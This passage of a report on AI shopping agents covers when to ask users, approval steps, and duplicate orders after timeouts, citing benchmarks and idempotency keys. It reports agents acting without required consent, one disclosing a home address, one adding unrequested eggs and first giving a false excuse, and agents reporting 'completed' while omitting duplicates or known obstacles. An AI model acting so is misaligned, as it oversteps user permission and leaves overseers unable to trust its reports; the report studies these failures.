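An agent can't ask about everything, and the threshold also helps it choose which questions to ask. If the user's default card is right nine times out of ten and using the wrong one causes $2 of annoyance, asking saves an average of 20 cents, so the agent should probably just use the default. If the agent is 90% sure which of a city's two airports the user means, it shouldn't buy the $400 ticket without asking, since the user can answer in five seconds.

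### What the shop doesn't publish

Some of the information an agent needs is missing because the shop doesn't publish it. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tested a program on 330 shops. Its task was to buy one item for delivery to a New York address, spend no more than the displayed price plus 25%, receive the item within ten days and be able to return it for 14 days. The program could work out the full cost at only 18 shops. At 178, the published pages didn't give enough information to work out the total, because of tax at 137 and delivery charges at 41. At the other 134, the program couldn't find, read or understand the necessary page.

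The figure of 18 overstates the problem for an agent that can fill a cart. The visitors read only product and policy pages, and many shops work out tax at checkout, once they have the address. In the kettle errand, the agent sees the full $59.40 at step 18, before it has spent anything. The rules also counted a total as undetermined if a page mentioned tax without giving a rate, even though an agent that knows the local rate is 8% can work out the $4.40 tax on a $49 kettle and $6 delivery. An AI model reviewed 192 of the program's verdicts on prices and terms and agreed with only 57% of the failures. It disagreed with the others mostly because the page did state the term.

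An agent comparing total prices at ten shops would have to go through most of the checkout at each one and then empty every cart it filled.

Unclear refund terms are harder to work around because L, the loss from a wrong booking, depends on them. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues also looked closely at four large companies. One, an airline, stated on one page that passengers could cancel within 24 hours without penalty and on another that part of the fare was not refundable. If the whole fare is refundable and the user reads the confirmation the same day, a wrong booking might cost only $15 in trouble, and the threshold for a flight worth $20 falls from 95% to 43%. The agent can't tell which L to use without knowing which page is right, so a cautious agent would use the higher one or ask the user.

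Missing information doesn't always prevent a decision. One resort's page listed a nightly rate but no tax information, so the agent couldn't tell whether the stay fit the user's budget. But the user also wanted free cancellation until the day before arrival, which the resort clearly didn't offer. The agent could therefore reject the offer without knowing the total price.

### Asking for approval

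The obvious remedy is to have the user approve each order, as ChatGPT Wallet and the UK version of Muse do. The software around the model enforces this step, so the model can't skip it.

Results are worse when the system relies on the model itself to remember to ask. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 375 office tasks with rules attached, such as "ask before deleting a customer record". The agents worked in a software development platform, a customer database and the back office of an online shop. They received the rules as part of their text input at every step. A task counted as completed if any of three attempts succeeded.

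| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed without breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 33.8% | 20.0% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26.0% | 15.0% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% |

On average, agents broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed. Failing to ask for consent was among the most common violations, along with making up information or improvising. AgentWorkflowMemory, which reuses routines from its earlier runs, failed to ask 37 times, compared with four for WorkArena-Legacy. Levy and colleagues suspect that the reused routines led it to continue when it should have stopped. An agent can also have a low count because it got lost before reaching the record it should have asked about, rather than because it was cautious.

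More rules also meant more violations. Agents completed 18.2% of tasks without a violation when one rule was in force and 7.1% when more than five were, although they completed about as many tasks overall when those with violations are counted. A shopper who wants the agent to ask before spending over $50, changing an address, accepting a substitute or starting a subscription has already set four rules.

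All three agents used GPT-4o, and none of the tasks was a consumer purchase, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how a Dot or Muse would behave. The test also compares the agent's message with a set wording, so an agent that asks in very different words could fail. The simulated user always says yes, so Levy and colleagues measured how often agents asked, but not how often asking would have prevented a mistake.

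An approval step at payment also misses irreversible actions that don't involve a payment. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, mentions a man who complained that Muse had given his home address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace without his knowledge. Such a disclosure involves no payment and can't be undone.

### Seventy-two eggs

In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs he hadn't asked for. He had given an AI agent a photo of his shopping list. The agent put four cartons of 18 eggs in his cart, and Smith checked out himself. In the conversation that Landymore describes, Smith asked why, and the agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. When Smith replied that the list had no such line, the agent conceded that it had added the eggs for no reason.

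Smith could have caught the mistake, since the eggs were in the cart, the quantity was absurd, and nothing happened until he acted. This single anecdote can't show how often people approve orders without reading them, but it does show that a human at the last step won't always catch an error. It supports the fourth premise of the argument, that no later check reliably catches what the agent missed.

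Suppose the agent's flight bookings are right 85% of the time and the user rejects only wrong ones. The user would have to catch at least 72% of the mistakes to bring the approved bookings up to the 95% threshold. A user who caught fewer would be better off without the agent, even if reading the bookings took no time.

Some mistakes are much easier to catch than others.

| Mistake | Visible on an approval screen? | What the user would have to do |
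|---|---|---|
| 72 eggs that weren't on the list | Yes, as a line of its own | Read the lines |
| A 1.0-litre kettle instead of 1.7 | Yes, in the product's name | Notice one number |
| Delivery on Monday instead of Friday | Usually | Compare the date with the deadline |
| A better offer from another seller | No | Search again |
| A television that can't play the family's videos | Rarely | Look up the specifications |

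The user can catch the last two only by doing the shopping again, which the agent was meant to spare them. Asking the user to approve a purchase therefore can't replace finding out at the start what they need.

Users will probably also read less carefully as agents improve, even while careful reading is still worthwhile. If 20 seconds of a user's time costs 11 cents, reading the order summary for a returnable kettle pays off until the agent gets more than about 99.3% of its orders right, provided the user catches every mistake. But at 98%, the user sees 49 good orders for each bad one and can easily get used to pressing "Approve". This habit does little harm with kettles, but the approval button looks much the same for a non-refundable flight, where the same 98% accuracy justifies up to $8 worth of checking, or 24 minutes at the same hourly rate.

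A more specific question would help. "Approve $143.20?" makes it easy to say yes without checking, while "Your list doesn't mention eggs. Keep 72?" shows the user the problem. To ask the second kind of question, the agent's program has to compare the cart with the request, as Veer does. The user then only has to judge the differences. Signed payment mandates don't help with this because they record what the user approved, not whether the user read it.

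### Agents that stop at the payment page

An agent that leaves the last click to the user can look incompetent in a benchmark. In one of WEBSTEP's accommodation tasks, Fara had to book the cheapest condo in Seattle with a pool for three guests. It found the right one at $485 a night, but stopped at the page with the "Confirm and pay" button because Microsoft had trained it to stop when a task requires personal and payment information. A test that checks only for a confirmed booking would record a failure, just as if the agent had never found the condo. ClawBench scores agents this way, though its agents are instructed to go ahead.

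Chung and colleagues avoid the problem by giving credit to an agent that reaches the decision point with the right item and enough information, even if it doesn't take the final action. All their success rates include such runs. This is fairer to Fara, but it gives the same credit to an agent that stops because it can't work the button. The scoring rule also doesn't require the rest of the order to be right. For a purchase, a better test would compare everything on the payment page (the dates, address, extras and total) with the request, and record separately whether the agent went on to pay.

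The difference between placing a wrong order and leaving the decision to the user matters when choosing an agent. One agent might always order and be right 85% of the time. A more cautious one might order only when it's sure, completing 60% of tasks correctly, leaving 40% to the user and placing no wrong orders. An ordinary benchmark would score the first agent 85% and the second 60%, even though the first would place a wrong order in 15% of tasks.

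| Agent | Benchmark score | Average value per kettle errand | Average value per flight errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always orders | 85% | $6.25 | −$43.00 |
| Orders only when sure | 60% | $6.00 | $12.00 |

The two agents differ very little when buying kettles. For flights, the agent with the higher score costs its user $43 per booking, not counting anything the user gains from the orders that the cautious agent hands over unfinished.

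## Finding out whether an order went through

Suppose an agent confirms that the order summary is correct and presses "Place order". The page loads for thirty seconds, and then the connection times out. The shop may never have received the order, or it may have accepted the order and sent a confirmation page that never arrived. The order may also still be queued on the shop's server and go through in a minute or an hour.

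The agent sees the same message in all three cases. If it presses the button again, the user may get two kettles, and if it gives up, the user may get none. The goal is exactly-once execution, which here means one kettle. Any program that sends requests over a network can run into this problem. A programmer usually decides in advance how the program should handle it, but an agent's language model decides on the spot.

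### LIMBO

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested these decisions in LIMBO, a simulated workplace with six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and a system for releasing software. The agents use structured tools instead of web pages. In a typical task, an agent bills three customers for an invoice and then emails the finance department. Every instruction ends by asking for each action to happen exactly once.

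LIMBO can disrupt a request in twelve ways. Some are easy to handle, such as a reply that the service is busy and the agent should try again later. The hard ones, such as a timeout, look the same to the agent whether or not the service carried out the request. After an error, the agent can check the service's records, wait on a simulated clock, or ask a simulated operator, who sees what happened and answers after 15 minutes.

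A ledger records every actual effect, and a program compares the ledger with the task, so no language model has to judge the runs. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the run still counts as a duplicate.

The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models. Li classifies six of them as frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and two as weaker. The averages exclude the ninth, GPT-4.1, because it completed only 87% of its planned runs.

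| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | A timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service carried it out but reported an error | A server error | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | A timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
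| The network delivered it twice | An ordinary success message | 74% | 75% |

These percentages cover only runs in which the fault occurred, and LIMBO doesn't measure how often real services fail this way. If one order in 1,000 were still in progress when the page timed out, a 56% duplicate rate would mean about one duplicate in every 1,800 orders.

When the reply was lost, the frontier models nearly always checked the records, found their action and moved on. When the service had never carried out the request, the agents still tried again and completed 99% of the tasks, with duplicates in only 0.6% of runs. They misread server errors more often, probably because such an error suggests that the action never happened. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini received a server error for an email that had already gone out, and sent it again without checking.

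Checking before retrying failed to prevent duplicates when the original request was still in progress. Claude Opus 5.5 posted an announcement on LinkedIn, got a timeout, looked through the recent posts, found nothing and posted again. Then the original post appeared too. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault in the same task but asked the operator instead of posting again, so the announcement appeared only once. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplicate rate for requests still in progress, at 25%.

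Some agents waited before trying again, but not long enough. All 123 that waited at least a minute before repeating a request still in progress created a duplicate. Nearly all were using records that took a few minutes to update. For example, an email that took 90 seconds to go out could take another two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, a total of three and a half minutes. The agents had allowed time only for the folder to update, not for the slow request.

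When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees nothing wrong, so it has no reason to check. The frontier models had almost identical duplicate rates, at about three quarters of cases. The remaining cases presumably produced no duplicates only because some actions are harmless to repeat or carry a label that prevents duplicates.

### Why checking can't guarantee one order

Li proves that no policy based only on checking can guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once if the request may take effect late and nobody knows the maximum delay.

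1. Suppose the first order is lost for good. The user will get a kettle only if the agent orders again, so an agent that always completes the errand must press the button again at some point, say within 30 minutes.
2. Now suppose the first order isn't lost, but stuck in a queue for two hours. During that time, the order history and the inbox look exactly as they would if the order were lost.
3. The agent can base its decision only on what it sees. Since it sees the same things, it presses the button again within 30 minutes here too.
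4. After two hours, the stuck order goes through and the user has two kettles.

An agent that waits longer before ordering again can still buy a duplicate if the delay is also longer. If the agent always orders again within time T, and the shop's records take up to λ to update, any delay longer than T + λ will produce a duplicate. An agent that never orders again avoids this, but leaves the user without a kettle whenever the first order was lost. The proof applies to better models too, because the evidence they would need doesn't exist yet.

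If the shop guarantees that an order either takes effect within ten minutes or not at all, the agent can find out whether it went through by waiting ten minutes, allowing time for the records to update, and then checking them. Li notes that few services publish such a time limit.

The proof is about guarantees, but a shopper might accept being right nearly always. Li tested how much waiting helps, using four models and software that delayed each repeated request for a set time and then checked the records. Slow requests always took 90 seconds in one version of the test and between 40 seconds and two hours in the other.

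| Rule | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Exactly once, variable delay | Average time per run, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| No waiting, but every service accepts idempotency keys | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Waiting works very well when delays are short and predictable. With the variable delays, even an hour was long enough in only 84% of cases. Li chose the range of delays, so this figure is not an estimate for real shops.

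### How an idempotency key solves it

Each request carries an idempotency key, a label such as "kettle-order-1", which the server stores. If a second request arrives with the same key, the server returns the result of the first one instead of acting again.

The agent then no longer needs to know what happened. It can keep sending the order with the same key until the shop acknowledges it. Every copy carries that key, including one stuck in a queue or delivered twice by the network, so at most one can take effect. If the shop eventually acknowledges the order, exactly one does.

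In LIMBO's standard version, only billing and one social media platform accepted keys. Li then made every action that was unsafe to repeat accept a key, changing only the tool descriptions besides. Without software to do it for them, the agents attached keys in 98% of runs. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, and from 61% to 9% for requests still in progress.

Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that misused keys. No duplicates occurred in the 432 cases where an agent repeated a request in progress with its original key. When the agent had sent the first request without a key, adding one later didn't help, and 68% of these 56 cases ended in a duplicate. In two other cases, the agent made up a new key for the second attempt, for example by adding "retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. Software that assigns one key to each intended purchase and doesn't let the model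 change it would prevent these mistakes.

When checking could resolve a fault, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates. When a request was still in progress or had been delivered twice, the model accounted for only 8%, while the service's rules, such as whether it accepted keys, accounted for 81%. The ordinary software around the model made hardly any difference in either case. A shopper can therefore avoid some duplicates by choosing a better agent, but only the shop can prevent the rest.

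### When wording changes the decision

An agent that has a key must also recognize the right one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested this with a single decision about a software task, such as creating an issue report. The request has timed out, and a lookup that may be out of date shows nothing. The model can retry with or without a key, wait, stop, or leave the matter unresolved.

Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if the key guarantees that it can't create a duplicate, or if there is proof that the first attempt has ended without effect and can't take effect later. An empty lookup isn't such proof. Without the guarantee or the proof, a retry may still turn out well, but only by luck.

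The prompt gave the original key and stated that reusing it was safe. Most versions also showed a second key that didn't protect the request. GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions with each description of this second key.

| Description of the second key | Reused the right key | Used the wrong key | Left it unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key shown | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
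| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

The warning that the second key was not a recommendation prevented wrong retries but also made Luna less likely to use the right key. Results were similar with three more prompts that called the second key some kind of recovery key and three more that described it neutrally. Luna reused the right key in 27 of 120 decisions with the recovery-key wording and in 113 of 120 with the neutral wording. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, which like Luna ran without extended reasoning, made the right choice every time, so this isn't a weakness of language models in general.

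In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the models no key and little information about how reliable the lookup was. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options. The effect came mainly from two of the four tasks. The researchers don't say which behavior is better, but the order of the options is unrelated to whether the first request took effect.

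Testing a single decision may also make a model look more cautious than it would be during a whole task. In a related test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, where it could take up to 40 actions, it created duplicates in 65% of runs where a request was still in progress. The tasks and settings differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but an agent with a whole task to finish has more chances to retry and perhaps more reason to.

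### Software that checks before retrying

A developer can have the surrounding software check whether an order went through instead of relying on the model to do so. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) built such a program in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. After an unclear error, it looks for the intended result and repeats the request only if the result is missing. It also attaches an idempotency key.

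They tested it on two simulated tasks: activating a customer's account with one welcome message, and recording an invoice. They ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times. At the highest fault level, duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second.

The program would add less to a good agent than these drops suggest. The comparison agent ran on a small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and was told to retry without checking and to leave out keys. In LIMBO, a similar program made almost no difference to the frontier models, which already checked without it. In a separate experiment by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, a version that checked but never retried had fewer duplicates than the full program, 20% against 28%, and completed more tasks. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance.

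Automatic retries without a check are much worse. Many software libraries automatically repeat a failed request without first reporting the failure to the model. When Li added this feature, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

A program that checks repeated requests can also make an agent less careful. Li built one that told the model it would verify any repeated request. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator less often when a request was still in progress, and its rate of duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The program couldn't detect a pending request any better than the model could, but the model seems to have relied on the program's check.

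### Pressing the button again in a real shop

None of these three studies used a web page. When a browser agent clicks a button, the page's code sends the request, along with any key. On an ordinary checkout page, the agent can't add a key to the request and usually can't see whether the page has sent one.

In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) argue that business software is still designed for a person at a screen. They propose tools that preview an action, require a key from the caller and check the result afterwards. But on an ordinary web page, the agent has to rely on protections that shops built for people who click twice.

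Shops commonly use several:

- **A disabled button.** The page greys out "Place order" after the first click. This stops a double click, but the button may work again after a reload.
- **A one-time code.** The checkout page contains a hidden code that the server accepts only once, so it works much like an idempotency key. If the agent reloads the page and gets a new code, the server may treat the next click as a new order.
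- **An emptied cart.** Once the shop accepts the order, a second click has nothing left to buy, unless the agent fills the cart again.
- **A redirect.** After the order, the server sends the browser to a separate confirmation page, which is safe to refresh. If the connection fails before the redirect arrives, refreshing may send the order again, though browsers usually warn about this.
- **A duplicate check.** The shop questions or rejects a second identical order within a few minutes.

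A shop may also use a key when it asks its payment company to charge the card. That prevents two charges for the same order, but if the agent has created two orders, each will normally have its own key and its own charge.

An agent is therefore probably less likely to order two kettles than LIMBO's figures for unprotected requests suggest. But it can't tell from the page which protections the shop uses, so it should look for the order before pressing the button again.

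| Where to look | If there is a sign of the order | If there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Order history | A new order for this kettle settles the question | The order may be in progress, or the list may be out of date |
| Cart | An empty cart suggests that the shop accepted the order | A full cart suggests that it hasn't yet |
| Email | A confirmation with an order number is strong evidence | The message may be late or in the spam folder |
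| Card records | A pending $59.40 payment shows that the bank received a request, but the shop may still have no order | The payment may not have appeared yet |

Finding the order usually confirms that it went through, but failing to find it doesn't prove that it didn't, because the records may lag. In LIMBO, agents that checked after a lost reply sometimes still repeated the request, creating duplicates in 0.8% of cases when the records were up to date and 13.4% when they lagged. If the user is signed in, order history is the best place to start, since the agent may not have access to the user's email or bank account. A guest may have no order history.

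Agents in LIMBO created fewer duplicates when they had no records to check. On a social media platform with no list of posts, frontier models duplicated actions in 13% of runs where a request had taken or would take effect. The rate was about 30% for unprotected actions on services with records. On the platform without a list, the agents usually asked the operator. In a shop, the nearest equivalent is customer service, which may be slower and less well informed than LIMBO's operator. The user can check a bank account, but neither the user nor the agent can see the shop's queue.

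### Whether to risk a second order

An agent that finds no sign of the first order can decide whether to order again by using the same thresholds as for the original purchase. Ordering again makes sense when the chance that the first order hasn't gone through and never will is above 60% for the kettle and above 95% for the non-refundable flight.

As an invented example, suppose 60% of timed-out orders have gone through, 35% are lost and 5% are still in progress. If the order history is up to date and shows no order, the agent can rule out that the order went through. The chance that it was lost is then 35/40, or 87.5%. At those odds, the agent should order the kettle again, but not the flight.

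If four-fifths of the slow orders would have gone through in the next hour and the history still shows nothing after that hour, the chance that the order was lost rises to 35/36, or 97%. Ordering the flight again then makes sense too, provided the fare hasn't changed. The agent might as well wait the hour for the kettle, because it is only Tuesday and express delivery takes two days.

### "Completed"

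In LIMBO's main experiment, 1,279 runs had at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain, although the final report had a place for this. A user who read only such a report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

Many of these agents had no evidence of the duplicate. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw only one ordinary success, and a request still in progress could take effect after the agent had filed its report. The 90% therefore measures how often the reports were wrong, not how often agents hid something. But an agent that got a timeout had evidence that something unusual had happened and could have mentioned it.

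OpenAI found a related problem in its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work, according to the company's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the increase appeared in two tests, with obstacles such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

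In the kettle example, the agent should report the order number and also say that the first attempt timed out and that it pressed the button again. The user then knows to check for a second order and can cancel any duplicate before it ships.
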